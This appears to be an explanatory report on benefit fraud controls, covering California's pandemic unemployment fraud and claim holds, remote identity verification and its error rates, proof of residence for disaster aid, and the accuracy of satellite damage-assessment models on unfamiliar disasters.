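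If fraud rose and nothing else changed, a flagged claim would therefore be more likely to be fraudulent. But in a real surge, fraudsters learn to evade the filter, and honest people with unusual work histories rush through forms they haven't seen before. Suppose the filter now catches 50% of fraud and flags 15% of honest claims, and the number of claims has risen tenfold.

| | Ordinary week | Surge, filter works as before | Surge, with evasion and more honest errors |
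|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claims | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Frauds held | 90 | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Frauds missed | 10 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Honest people held | 495 | 4,500 | 13,500 |
| Precision | 15% | 67% | 27% |

When more fraudsters evade the filter and honest claimants make more errors, the share of held claims that are fraudulent is still higher than in an ordinary week, but the agency wrongly holds 27 times as many people and misses 500 times as many frauds.

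Precision is an average over all flagged claims, so the agency shouldn't simply compare it with the threshold. The 18,500 claims flagged in the worst case might include 6,000 with strong signs of fraud, of which 4,000 are fraudulent, and 12,500 with weak signs, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The probability of fraud is 67% in the first group and 8% in the second. At a threshold of 2%, the agency should hold both groups. At 40%, it should hold only the claims with strong signs. It would then catch 4,000 fraudulent claims instead of 5,000, but the number of honest claims held would fall from 13,500 to 2,000.

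### What California had when the surge began

California's Employment Development Department had used more advanced anti-fraud software before the pandemic but had given it up. In late 2014, its investigators began using a program from Pondera Solutions, a local start-up, that searched public and private databases for ineligible applicants and for repeated addresses and phone numbers. According to CalMatters, the department bought it with a $1.75 million federal grant. Investigators received up to 300 alerts a day, including possible claims by prisoners and applications from computers abroad. Within three months, the software had flagged $118 million in potential fraud, when the state was paying about $6 billion a year in benefits.

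The department dropped the software in 2016. It now says the costs exceeded the benefits and its existing system was catching the same cases. The state also blames the loss of about $2 million a year in federal funding. Vern Pierson, a district attorney who led a state working group on insurance fraud, says the real reason was that the software found more fraud than the department could handle. Steve Sheehan, who managed the investigators, had asked for more investigators. These explanations are partly compatible, since alerts are of little use if nobody can investigate them. But the $118 million was only suspected fraud, and it is hard to say whether the department made a mistake without knowing how many alerts were correct.

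The case for comparing claims with prison records was much clearer. A person in prison is not available for work, so an accurate match means the claim is ineligible, whether the prisoner or someone else filed it. By 2016, 35 states were comparing claims with state prison records. California's department told legislators in 2018, 2019 and 2020 that it was considering doing the same. It later estimated that it had paid about $810 million on some 45,000 claims that matched prisoners' details.

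Once the surge began, the department could not act on many of the warnings it did have. The California State Auditor sampled two days in each of April, May and June 2020 and found more than 1,000 suspicious claims in each day's report. Two employees had to stop the payments by hand, and the department did not automate this step until late July. A separate comparison with employers' records produced 840,000 matches between March and November. Each match suggested that the claimant was working or that somebody had stolen a working person's identity. Staff did not stop payment on a claim until they reviewed its match, and by the end of November they had reviewed only 113,000.

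The department also did not know which filters worked. State law required it to review its anti-fraud practices periodically and identify those of little value, but it could not show the auditor any such review after 2015. An agency that does not know which filters work cannot estimate the probability that a flagged claim is fraudulent, so it cannot apply the threshold rule.

### The frozen debit cards

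California paid benefits onto debit cards issued by Bank of America. When the department stops a claim, the claimant gets no new payments, but when the bank freezes her card, she also loses access to money she has already received and may need for that week's food. A wrongful freeze is therefore usually more harmful than a wrongful stop.

In July 2020 the bank sent the department a list of almost 66,000 suspicious accounts, and in early September it sent another of more than 150,000. The department could not show the auditor that it had responded to either list. On 18 September the bank sent a list of more than 309,000 accounts that it planned to freeze. Within a week the department approved freezing 271,000 of these and added 73,000 of its own, and the bank froze all 344,000.

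Honest claimants soon complained that they couldn't pay bills or feed their families. On 5 October the department asked the bank to unfreeze all the accounts, although it had no analysis to support that decision either. The bank refused, citing its duty under federal law to prevent fraud, and required the department to verify each claimant individually. By 10 December the department had verified about 7,500. At its average pace since the freeze, it would have needed about two years to verify just the 72,000 frozen accounts that an outside consultant had judged to be at low risk of fraud.

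The department also had no central record of which accounts were frozen. When a legislator asked on 7 October who had frozen the cards, the department's director attributed the freezes to the bank's fraud protection and did not mention that the department had ordered them. In November, 59 legislators wrote to the bank's chief executive, believing that the department's role was much smaller than it was.

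In 2022 federal financial regulators fined Bank of America $225 million for what they called "botched disbursement" of unemployment money in California and other states. The bank had told legislators that most of the fraud came from criminals enrolling with false or stolen identities, that the department was responsible for checking identities, and that the bank had lost $178 million on the contract in 2020. Class actions against the bank and the department were still pending when CalMatters published its investigation in 2023.

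### The million claims stopped in December

In December 2020 the department hired a fraud consultant to examine nearly 10 million claims filed during the pandemic. The consultant flagged 1.1 million as potentially fraudulent. The department stopped payment on them without warning the claimants, who then had to prove their identity through a new online service or lose their accounts. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, the department eventually confirmed that 600,000 of the claims were legitimate. Those claimants went several weeks without benefits.

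Nancy Farias, who became the department's director in 2022, told CalMatters that the department had followed other states' advice and set its filters "on the high end" of what the technology could do. The filter flagged about 11% of the nearly 10 million claims it examined. If the 600,000 were the only honest claims among those flagged, the wrongly flagged claims made up roughly 6% of all claims examined, close to the 5% of honest claims wrongly flagged in the worked example. The error rate among honest claimants may not have looked alarming, even though a rate like that stops payments to hundreds of thousands of people when applied to so many claims.

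The filter's precision was at most about 45%, because if 600,000 of the 1.1 million flagged claims were legitimate, no more than 500,000 were fraudulent. This assumes that few thieves passed the identity check. The true figure was probably lower, because the department had not confirmed the remaining 500,000 claims, and some of those claimants must have been honest people who did not complete the check.

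The table shows how much the estimate of honest claims stopped depends on the share of honest claimants who never verified their identity. If that share was 25%, the 600,000 who did verify were the other 75%, so the department had stopped 800,000 honest claims.

| Honest claimants who never verified | Honest claims stopped | Fraudulent claims stopped | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 600,000 | 500,000 | 45% |
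| 10% | 667,000 | 433,000 | 39% |
| 25% | 800,000 | 300,000 | 27% |

Many honest claimants had already used up their benefits by the time the department wrote to them, so they had little to gain by replying. Others had tried to send documents and given up. Silence is still some evidence of fraud, since thieves often can't produce the right papers, but it is weaker evidence when more honest claimants also stay silent. If 90% of thieves and 10% of honest claimants fail to reply, silence multiplies the odds of fraud by nine, but if 50% of honest claimants fail to reply, it multiplies them by only 1.8. The department could have estimated the honest share by phoning a random sample of people who had not answered.

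The auditor found that the department instead treated disqualifications for failing to reply as evidence that it had deterred fraud. The department relied on the same assumption when it estimated $1.3 billion in fraud against the regular state programme. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought the true amount might be as little as $100 million.

The number of claims stopped is uncertain. In its reply to the auditor, the Employment Development Department (2021) said it had stopped payment on 1.4 million of 9.7 million claims, 300,000 more than the Legislative Analyst's Office counted. The department also reported contacting more than 1.2 million claimants about their identity and over 150,000 about other eligibility questions, which may explain part of the difference. If 1.4 million claims were stopped and only 600,000 of them were legitimate, precision would be at most 57%. But the 600,000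 figure comes from the Legislative Analyst's Office's smaller total, and some of the additional 300,000 claims were probably legitimate too.

The hold also came after the department had already paid $19.5 billion, an average of about $16,000 each, to the 1.2 million claimants whose identities it now questioned. Stopping their claims in December could save only future payments. Because that saving was smaller, the threshold rule required stronger evidence of fraud than it would have before the first payment.

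California's estimates of its total losses changed as these cases were resolved. In January 2021 the auditor counted $10.4 billion in payments on about 597,000 claims whose owners had not confirmed their identity. The department's estimate later rose to around $30 billion, then fell to $20 billion. The $30 billion figure is close to the sum of the $10.4 billion and the $19.5 billion under question. The $20 billion figure is close to what that sum would be if about half of the questioned money had gone to honest people and was left out. This match may be a coincidence. Analysts at LexisNexis separately estimated the losses at $32 billion.

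### Why more holds could have been right

California also held too few claims for part of 2020. From April to August, the department switched off a safeguard that stopped payment when staff doubted a claimant's identity, because it wrongly believed other safeguards would catch the same claims. The auditor found that the department paid more than $1 billion on almost 77,000 claims whose claimants it never identified. It also paid $490 million on 93,000 claims before confirming that the claimants were genuine.

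These figures allow a rough test of the threshold rule. Had the department kept the safeguard, it would have held 170,000 claims. At most 45% of them were fraudulent, the same upper limit as in December, so most of the people affected would have been honest. But the holds could have saved up to $1 billion, or about $10,800 for every honest claimant delayed. Unless a wrongful hold did more harm than that, keeping the safeguard would have been the better choice. If a quarter of the 77,000 were honest people who never replied, the figure falls to about $6,700, which is still large compared with the harm of a few weeks' delay. If the queue had been ten weeks long, dropping the safeguard might have been the better choice.

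GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion nationwide from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid. GAO reviewed a sample of payments, matched it against other federal databases, and used a statistical model of claims and economic conditions to help extend the results to all 53 schemes. For PUA, it started with a Labor Department sample of 2,540 payments and examined 260 of them more closely. It looked for signs of fraud such as a dead claimant, unreported wages or an invalid Social Security number, then followed up matches in the states' case files. One payment in the sample used an email address that also appeared on more than 2,000 others.

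The Labor Department objected to this method, saying the estimate was probably too high. GAO replied that its range reflected the size and design of the sample, and that it had used several data sources and validity checks to allow for the difficulty of identifying fraud. The objection has some merit, because signs of fraud are not proof and a few misjudged cases in a small sample can represent billions of dollars. But states had identified only $5.3 billion in fraud by March 2023. Even if GAO's lower figure were twice the true amount, states would have found only about a tenth of the fraud. The department has since cited GAO's estimate in its 2026 guidance to states.

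States had recovered just $1.2 billion of the fraudulent payments they identified, so for an agency setting a threshold, a missed fraud costs close to the full amount paid.

Many states had few fraud controls when PUA began. In 2023, GAO asked state agencies which controls they had used in the programme, and 47 states and the District of Columbia replied.

| Control | By April 2020 | By June 2020 | Highest month |
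|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Checking government-issued identification | 35% | 58% | 85% |
| Identity checks by an outside company | 19% | 29% | 79% |
| Integrity Data Hub, which compares claims across states | 48% | 63% | 83% |
| Checking the internet address used to file | 48% | 69% | 88% |
| Data analytics | 44% | 58% | 92% |

These are the states' own answers about events three years earlier, and a state that used a control may not have applied it to every claim. One state began outside identity checks in August 2020 but did not apply them to people it had already approved. It therefore missed a July claim with several signs of fraud and paid more than $13,000 on it over 65 weeks.

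Until December 2020, Congress did not require applicants for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) to document their past work, and backdating increased the amount that could be lost before any check was complete. California paid almost $22,000 for 26 past weeks on one claim and never identified the claimant. PUA claims fell considerably after the state began requiring a separate request for backdated payments in September 2020, although the auditor could not establish that the new requirement caused the drop. An agency could withhold a large backdated sum on weaker evidence of fraud than it would need to withhold the current week's benefit, because it can hold back past payments without cutting off all of an honest claimant's income.

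Michael Horowitz, who chaired the federal Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, told CalMatters that states had faced a "false choice" between paying immediately and checking properly, when they could have spent a week matching data. The earlier figures support him under some conditions. If 10% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, delaying every claim by a week costs the 90,000 honest claimants $18 million, at $200 each. Paying the fraudulent claims would cost $90 million, at $9,000 each, so the delay is worthwhile if the matching catches at least 20% of them. Washington State similarly paused payments for two days in May 2020 after detecting claims that appeared to use stolen data. If it stays short, a delay for everyone can do less harm than a long delay for the people a filter flags.

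### Federal pressure in 2026

States have since tightened their checks. Most now verify identity as a core part of the claims process, either for everyone or for claims that look risky, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity Brief* (2026). The brief says states' vigilance has dramatically reduced payments to identity thieves, but that states need continued funding to maintain these defences.

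The federal government is still trying to recover money from fraudulent pandemic claims. In May 2026 it told card issuers to freeze accounts linked to those claims until 31 December 2026, so that money in dormant accounts would not pass to state unclaimed property agencies, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Department of Labor, Office of Inspector General jointly demand financial institutions*. Freezing an account that nobody has used for years should do much less harm than the 2020 freezes did. However, the list of accounts is confidential, and some may be dormant because an honest claimant never got her card unfrozen.

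On 17 June 2026 the Labor Department wrote to the governors of 53 states and territories to demand immediate action on fraud, waste and abuse. The acting secretary, Sonderling (2026), threatened to withhold states' administrative funding "for the first time in modern history". He singled out six states that together made more than $2.4 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2025. New York accounted for about $751 million of this, nearly 23% of what the state paid out.

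These figures do not show how much was fraud, because improper payments also include errors. The letter states that New York, California and Massachusetts had the highest reported fraud rates of the six, but does not give the rates. The U.S. Department of Labor's press release, *US Department of Labor demands immediate action from governors on unemployment insurance*, describes New York as losing about $2 million a day "to fraud and improper payments", which is its improper payments divided by 365. The department did not immediately answer the Associated Press's questions about the alleged fraud, according to ABC News' *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud* (2026). A spokesperson for California's governor blamed the first Trump administration for lax rules and a rushed distribution of benefits during the pandemic, and said the state now outperformed others in addressing fraud.

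Neither the letter nor the press release sets a limit on wrongful holds or denials. A state that responded only to the threat would treat missed fraud as more expensive and lower its threshold for holding claims, whether or not its staff could resolve the extra holds. The department promised more specific directives. Its planning guidance for fiscal year 2027 covers both fraud risk management and programme performance, so states will still have to report on more than improper payments.

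The threat may also be hard to carry out. According to Stocktonia's *Trump is threatening unemployment funds in California, other states* (2026), the Labor Department can withhold all of a state's administrative grant but not part of it, and no state has come close to losing its grant since the 1970s. The grant pays for the staff who investigate fraud and release wrongly held claims. A state that lost it would hold claims longer and leave more fraud unexamined, which would raise both costs in the threshold rule.

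## Verifying identity and residence when records do not match

An agency can hold more claims for identity checks if it can resolve each one quickly. Agencies commonly check the details a claimant types against government or commercial records, or compare the claimant's face with the photograph on an identity document.

### What each check can prove

If a claimant's details match the Social Security and driver's licence records, a person with those details exists and the claimant knows them, but the claimant could still be a thief who bought the details.

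Commercial checks add information about how the claimant is applying. Route Fifty's *California rolls out AI-powered ID verification for benefits* (2025) reports that California's newest check, from the company Socure, considers the claimant's device and whether the internet address is domestic or foreign. A thief who knows a victim's birth date may still be using an unfamiliar phone and an email address created that week, but so may an honest person who has just replaced a lost phone. People who are young, newly arrived in the country or without a bank account also leave few commercial records to match.

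For a face check, the claimant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. The software tests whether the document looks genuine, whether the selfie shows a live person, and whether the two faces match. Stolen personal details alone will not pass this test, but a good forgery with the thief's own photograph might. A fraudster can also trick a real person into completing the check.

None of these checks shows that the claimant lost a job or lived in a flooded house, so an agency has to establish those facts separately.

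### How exact matching favours thieves

An appendix to the California strike team's report lists 22 rules that sent claims to staff for identity checks. Richardson and Pahlka calculated that these rules had flagged about 4.2 million claims in total since the online application opened. Most of the rules fall into five groups, and each has an ordinary explanation.

| What triggered the flag | A possible honest explanation |
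|---|---|
| Name or birth date differed from Social Security or licence records | Nickname, marriage, hyphenated surname or typing error |
| No licence, an out-of-state licence or no licence record | The claimant does not drive or has recently moved |
| Claimant did not correctly report a benefit claim from the past two years | She forgot it or did not think a disability claim counted |
| Name or birth date differed from the department's own files | She has changed her name, or someone mistyped it years ago |
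| A government database was unavailable or the check had not run | The fault had nothing to do with her |

The application form itself caused some of the errors. It hid the Social Security number behind asterisks as the claimant typed, and the site did not work properly on mobile devices, which 39% of applicants were using in June 2020. One wrong digit sent the claim to staff. The department began showing the digits by default on 7 September. Careful typing did not always prevent a mismatch, because federal and state databases sometimes held conflicting information about the same person, as the strike team noted in a shorter report, *Recommendations to Set Path for Reform at the Employment Development Department* (Richardson and Pahlka, 2020).

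Fraudsters had less trouble because many used software to copy stolen records into the form. CalMatters quotes Pahlka's explanation that a fraudulent application matches the official sources because "it is usually a copy of precisely that data".

Exact matching can detect less fraud than checking the same number of claims at random. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 claims use stolen identities, and the details fail to match on 10% of honest claims but only 2% of stolen ones. The check flags 900 honest claims and 20 fraudulent ones, so about 2% of the flagged claims are fraudulent. A random selection of 920 claims would include about 92 fraudulent ones, so in this example a mismatch is evidence that the claimant is honest.

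Methods for matching records usually assume that errors are accidental. They ask how much more likely two records are to agree if they belong to the same person than if they belong to different people:

strength of a match = P(details agree | same person) ÷ P(details agree | different people)

If birth dates agree for 98% of genuine claimants and for one in 20,000 pairs of strangers, a match multiplies the odds that the records belong to the same person by 19,600. Birth dates are therefore very good at distinguishing two people with the same name. But if a thief has copied the birth date, it will agree perhaps 99% of the time. The multiplier then falls to 0.98 ÷ 0.99, or about one, so a match is almost no help in telling whether the applicant is the genuine claimant or the thief.

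An agency can accept "Bill" for "William", ignore hyphens and treat a middle initial as matching the full middle name. This reduces security only slightly, because thieves who copy the record would have passed the stricter test too. Some conflicts still deserve attention, such as a claim under a Social Security number that somebody else has already used to claim. California had three rules meant to detect this, and the strike team proposed replacing them with a single, more specific rule that would produce fewer false positives.

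### What happened when California added ID.me

The strike team wanted a check that met Identity Assurance Level 2, a federal standard for remote proof of identity. The next level requires the person to appear in person. The state approached 16 vendors, received 14 proposals and chose ID.me. In *Reforming Unemployment Insurance to Support American Workers and Businesses*, Taylor (2024), the company's senior director of fraud, described three ways to verify identity through its service: an online check that people complete alone, a video call with an employee, and an in-person option.

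The Employment Development Department (EDD) launched the service at the end of its two-week pause in October 2020. It invited more than 136,000 people to return and apply, and 64,950 people verified their identity in the first six days, according to EDD's presentation to legislators (2020). The software was soon clearing just over 90% of new online claims without staff, up from about 57%.

The California State Auditor found that about 20% of the legitimate claimants who tried ID.me in its first eight weeks, just under 144,000 people, could not verify their identity. The 90% clearance figure excludes them because they could not file online. If 100 legitimate claimants tried to apply, about 80 would get through ID.me and the software would clear about 72 of their claims. The 20% figure depends on ID.me's own estimate of how many failures were suspected fraud. If the company wrongly suspected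 some legitimate claimants, more than 20% of them failed.

EDD has since published longer-term results, based on figures from ID.me. The table draws on EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment*, which covers the service up to the end of 2022, and its two later assessments. The later rows cover only unemployment claimants.

| Period | People who started | Verified | Failed | Gave up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
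| October 2020 to December 2022 | 7,819,761 | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| January to November 2023 | 692,944 | 69% | 23% | 7% |
| January to September 2024 | 1,152,943 | 87% | 6% | 6% |

The people who failed verification included both thieves and honest people, and the estimates for the first period of how many were thieves are hard to believe. ID.me said it had stopped 2,638,764 fraudsters, but only 2,624,336 people failed. For ID.me's figure to be right, everyone who failed would have to be a fraudster, along with more than 14,000 of the people who gave up. Yet the auditor had already counted almost 144,000 apparently legitimate people who failed in eight weeks. Some of them may have passed later, but surely not all.

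The estimate for 2023 is more plausible. EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment* (2023) attributes 78,247 of the 161,044 failures, about half, to potential fraud. If the other 82,797 people were honest, the check rejected about 13% of the honest people who started it.

Most of the apparent improvement in 2024 may come from people who did not need a new check. In the latest assessment, EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment*, 647,928 of the 1,005,984 verified claimants were "pre-verified", presumably meaning they had already passed an ID.me check. Among the other claimants who started the check, about 71% passed and 14% failed. The 2023 figures do not separate pre-verified people, so it is unclear whether the check became easier for newcomers.

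Video calls helped verify many people whom the software could not. Of the 125,999 people who tried one and reached a result in 2023, 70% passed. But 77% of those who failed verification had never tried a call. Calls require a good internet connection, which parts of California lack, and callers may have to wait. After the state's mass hold at the end of 2020, some applicants waited days, according to Biometric Update's *Colorado launching ID.me biometric identity verification to fight pandemic claims fraud*. The average wait in early 2022 was still 75.6 minutes, though EDD later reported a wait of three minutes. Hiring a contractor moves the manual work out of the agency, but the contractor still needs enough staff for a surge.

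### People who never start the check

The mass hold also showed that many people never reach the identity check. EDD directed 1.1 million of the affected claimants to verify themselves. By 18 February 2021, about 409,000 had done so, 71,000 had failed or given up, and 10,000 were partway through, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. Another 454,000, some of them presumably thieves, had never opened the email, far more than had failed or abandoned the check. Among the people known to have started the check, 83% had passed.

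A year later EDD faced a similar problem with disability insurance, after thieves misused medical providers' licences to support false claims. It offered identity verification through ID.me to about 159,000 claimants linked to those providers, and 6% verified their identity. It sent letters to another 181,000, and about 20% replied. EDD's *Employment Development Department Issues Unemployment Insurance and Disability Insurance Updates* (2022) treats the low response as confirmation that most of the claims were fraudulent.

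The department had better grounds for this inference than it had in 2020, because these claims were already linked to a known scheme. Even so, the response to letters was more than three times the response to ID.me. The two groups may have contained different amounts of fraud, but some ill or disabled people may also find it easier to answer a letter than to take a selfie.

In August 2025, EDD began replacing ID.me with Socure as the first identity check. Claimants previously left the department's website to verify their identity, and the department could not see why some never came back. Socure's check runs within the department's site. Claimants who do not pass go on to ID.me, and staff decide the cases that neither service can settle. In *EDD Hardens Its Identity Verification Defenses* (Industry Insider — California), the department's chief information officer said that a claimant's device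 history and location could help confirm other details, so the check does not depend on one fixed set of records.

EDD (2026) reports that by July 2026 more than 415,000 people had verified their identity through Socure, and over 80% of customers finished within seconds. This is a large improvement in speed over a ten-day postal deadline, but the department has not published how many honest people fail the new check or how many thieves pass it.

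### Errors by skin tone, age and income

The best test of how remote identity checks treat different groups comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other US federal agencies. About 4,000 people supplied personal details, a photograph of their identity document and a selfie, and researchers ran these through five commercial products. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reports that the researchers compared the results by age, gender, race, ethnicity and skin tone, but did not name the vendors.

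The best product, code-named Marmot, rejected 10.5% of genuine people (±4.5 percentage points). The next best, Badger, rejected 14.3%. Both gave similar results for every group, but a third product worked less well for people with darker skin, according to Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective if you pick the right*. These results were preliminary. A vendor can reduce false rejections by accepting weaker matches, but this can also let in more impostors, so a buyer needs to know both error rates.

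Even the best product could overwhelm an agency during a surge. California received roughly 60,000 online claims a day in August 2020. If all of them had come from honest people and 10.5% had failed a face check, about 6,300 people a day would have needed another way to prove their identity, more than twice as many as staff could handle.

Earlier tests had found larger problems. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets the federal identity standards, found that most of the face-matching algorithms it studied performed differently across demographic groups. A later test by the Department of Homeland Security traced errors mainly to cameras that captured dark skin poorly, and less to the algorithms, which had improved greatly. Government Executive (2023) reports both findings and a warning from the Labor Department's inspector general to use "extreme caution" with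 face matching in unemployment insurance.

If cameras cause many of the errors, people with cheap or old phones may fail more often. GSA planned to examine whether newer or more expensive phones had lower rejection rates, but the results reported so far do not include income or phone price. An agency could measure this by recording each person's phone model and the step at which any failure occurs.

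The case for mandatory face checks also weakens once a surge has passed. In February 2022, California's Legislative Analyst's Office accepted that using ID.me had been justified during the crisis but urged legislators to reconsider the requirement, according to Government Technology's *California LAO Urges Reconsideration of Biometric Fraud Detection*. StateScoop reported that Massachusetts dropped face matching as its claims returned to normal.

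### Proving residence after a disaster

Eligibility for disaster aid is harder to verify because applicants must also prove a connection to a particular home. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gives US households money for temporary housing, repairs and other urgent needs. It checks identity and occupancy, meaning that the applicant lived in the damaged home as their main residence. For repair money, it also checks ownership. FEMA first searches public records automatically and asks for documents if the search fails.

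Displacement makes honest applicants look fraudulent. A woman whose house has burned down may apply from her cousin's home in another state, on a borrowed phone, with no papers. A distant location, an unfamiliar device and missing original documents are also typical of applications from fraud rings. Online checks may not be available either. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, much of western North Carolina had no mobile service for days.

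Shared addresses cause a similar problem. FEMA generally helps each household once, so a second application from the same address may be a duplicate or a theft. It may also come from a lodger, a family in a converted garage, or a neighbour in a mobile home park where every home has the same street number. The number of applications helps to separate these cases, because shared housing can easily explain three applications from one address but not 90 from a three-bedroom house.

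Ownership records are unreliable where families pass on homes informally. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, FEMA refused tens of thousands of applicants because it could not confirm that they owned their homes. Many had inherited a house without registering the transfer or had built on a relative's land. The Almeda fire in Oregon in 2020 destroyed many mobile homes whose residents owned their homes but rented the plots, so a search of land records would have found the park's owner.

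A high refusal rate does not by itself show that these checks are faulty, because FEMA also turns away people whose insurance covers the damage and people claiming for second homes. FEMA has also sent letters telling applicants they were ineligible when it only needed another document, and some of them would reasonably have given up on their applications.

In 2018 FEMA began accepting sworn declarations of ownership from Hurricane Maria survivors. In September 2021 it began accepting a wider range of documents nationwide, and allowed a signed statement as a last resort for inherited homes and mobile homes. Relying on applicants' own statements makes false claims easier, as Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) showed. But an inspector can visit a house, which makes the claim easier to check than one for a self-employed person's lost income. Someone abroad using a copied address would be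 unable to meet the inspector there, show her the home or introduce her to neighbours.

### Which checks to try first

An agency should start with the quickest check and ask for a different kind of evidence at each later step. If the details a claimant typed match the agency's records, asking for more details from the same records will not stop a thief who has a full copy of them.

| Step | What the agency does | If it does not settle the matter |
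|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match government records, allowing for nicknames and small errors | Show the claimant what to correct, and retry later if a database is down |
| 2 | Check the phone, device and address history | Treat missing history as unknown, not as suspicious |
| 3 | Offer a selfie, a video call or an in-person appointment | Let the claimant switch to another option without starting again |
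| 4 | Have a trained employee examine the evidence | Accept other proof, such as confirmation from an employer or landlord |

The agency should check residence separately from identity. A claimant who has proved her identity but lost her deed needs an inspection or a signed statement, because another selfie would not show where she lives.

An agency has to set up in-person verification before a surge. Suppose 100,000 honest people apply in a week, 80% pass the first two steps, and 70% of the rest pass the third, a selfie or video call. The remaining 6,000 people need in-person verification. At 15 minutes each, that takes 1,500 hours of staff time, or about 43 employees working 35 hours that week. If half of the people who reach the third step never try it, 13,000 people remain and the agency needs about 93 employees.

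In-person identity checks could take place in agency offices, libraries, post offices or disaster centres, with home visits for people who cannot travel. Claimants who have lost every document could let staff compare their faces with the photographs that the motor vehicle department already holds. Meeting each claimant takes time, but it also slows fraud, because a person who used stolen data to file 90 claims in an afternoon would have to appear 90 times to prove them.

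## Assessing flood and storm damage with models trained on earlier disasters

Once an insurer or aid agency knows who lived in a house, it has to find out how badly the disaster damaged the house. An inspector can visit only a few houses a day, so some organisations use software to make a first estimate from satellite, aircraft or drone images. The software was often trained on images of earlier disasters, and damage from the new one may look different.

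### From an image to a payment

The software needs an image from after the disaster and a map of building outlines. In *HASTE*, Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft platform that classifies each pixel of the image and then gives every building a score:

damage score = damaged pixels inside the outline ÷ all usable pixels inside the outline

The organisation decides how to use the score. It might release an advance payment for a high score and send an inspector for a middling one. It might leave a claim with a low score in the ordinary queue, or refuse it.

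The charity GiveDirectly used damage scores only to help decide where to offer money. After Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022, staff labelled about 500 buildings in aerial photographs as damaged or undamaged, and Google's SKAI model predicted damage for hundreds of thousands more. GiveDirectly combined the predictions with poverty data to choose small areas, then invited food stamp recipients there to enrol through an app they already used. Enrolment took three minutes on average, and more than 90% of recipients received their $700 within a day.

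According to GiveDirectly's *How AI helped 6x our disaster response speed* (2023), this campaign and one in Puerto Rico reached 4,748 households within weeks. In 2017, the charity took seven months to find and pay 6,363 recipients in person. The new method left out undocumented migrants, who cannot get food stamps, and people without smartphones. Fortune (2024) reports that GiveDirectly used the method again after Hurricanes Helene and Milton.

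### Why floods are hard to see from above

Wind damage such as stripped roofs and scattered debris is visible in images, but a flood can ruin floors, wiring and furniture without damaging the roof, and the water may have drained away before a satellite gets a clear view.

The standard training data has the same difficulty. *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019) provides satellite images from before and after 19 disasters, with 850,736 building outlines and four damage levels. The people who labelled the images could not see indoors, so they judged flood damage by the water outside. A building surrounded by water or mud counts as major damage. A house on stilts could therefore get that label with dry floors, while a house that flooded to the windowsills could count as undamaged if the water drained before the image was taken. Gupta and colleagues did not intend the scale as an authoritative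 damage rating.

Cloud can also hinder damage assessment. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, it blocked ordinary satellite images of part of Houston's Harris County for five days around the flood's peak. Radar can penetrate cloud, and a radar satellite produced a usable image within 36 hours of the peak, according to *ALTIS* (2026), which proposes a radar system for sorting flood claims by property.

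An insurer can estimate the depth of water in a house by finding the ground height at the flood's edge and subtracting the height of the floor. If the water reached 12.4 metres above sea level and the floor is at 12.3, the water in the house was about 10 centimetres deep. An error of 20 centimetres in the water level would either make the house look dry or triple the estimated depth.

The flood's edge is also hardest to find in towns, where water, buildings and shadows mix within a single pixel. *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits* (2026) compared mapped floods with actual ones by dividing the area they shared by the total area they covered together. With 30-metre pixels, this overlap was 44% to 63% on cropland but only 0% to 12% in built-up areas, for all six types of flood.

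### Accuracy on an unseen disaster

*Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) identifies two differences between disasters, in the share of buildings damaged and in what the damage looks like. A change in the share resembles label shift, but the usual correction for label shift can fail if the damage also looks different.

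Many published scores don't reflect either change because the models were tested on held-back images of the disasters they were trained on. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which teams trained models on 14 disasters and then applied them to two new ones, a 2025 wildfire in California and a 2025 hurricane in Jamaica. The models had to find each building and classify it as intact, damaged or destroyed. Entries were scored from 0 to 1, partly on how accurately they outlined the buildings.

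The team with the best score on familiar disasters, 0.513, scored only 0.069 on the new ones, where the eventual winner scored 0.182. The correlation between the teams' rankings on familiar and new disasters was only 0.35, so an insurer that chose a model by its results on past storms could easily choose badly. However, the test covered only two new disasters, and the satellite sensors and seasons had also changed.

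Models can also overestimate damage in unfamiliar disasters. In *Quantum-Grassmann-Plucker Token Mixing for Deep Learning-Based Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026), a standard network correctly classified 84.5% of undamaged buildings in familiar disasters but only 56.7% after an unfamiliar tornado in Tuscaloosa, Alabama. It classified about a third of the undamaged buildings in Tuscaloosa as having minor damage. An agency that used these classifications to pay for minor damage would have paid many people whose homes were intact.

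Some models' damage ratings depend partly on the surrounding buildings. In *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on the xBD dataset by inserting unaltered images of intact buildings into damaged streets. In disasters other than floods, the models classified 73% to 87% of these buildings as damaged. They also missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among intact ones. A family whose house is the only one in the street hit by a fallen tree is therefore especially likely to get a low damage score.

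### Which repairs helped

The best-supported way to improve these models is to label some buildings from the new disaster. *BRIGHT* (2025) found that models averaged below 40% on a measure of overlap when they had no examples from the new disaster, compared with 48% to 52% in ordinary tests. All the models improved when given a small number of labels from that disaster.

Robinson and colleagues measured how many labels a model needs. With labels for 1% of the training buildings in each disaster (a few dozen), their best models reached an AUC of 0.84. With 10% they reached 0.91, which beat the 0.88 of a standard network trained on every label from all the disasters. They tested each model on other parts of the same disaster, so the results show that local labels help but don't show how well a model would work without them.

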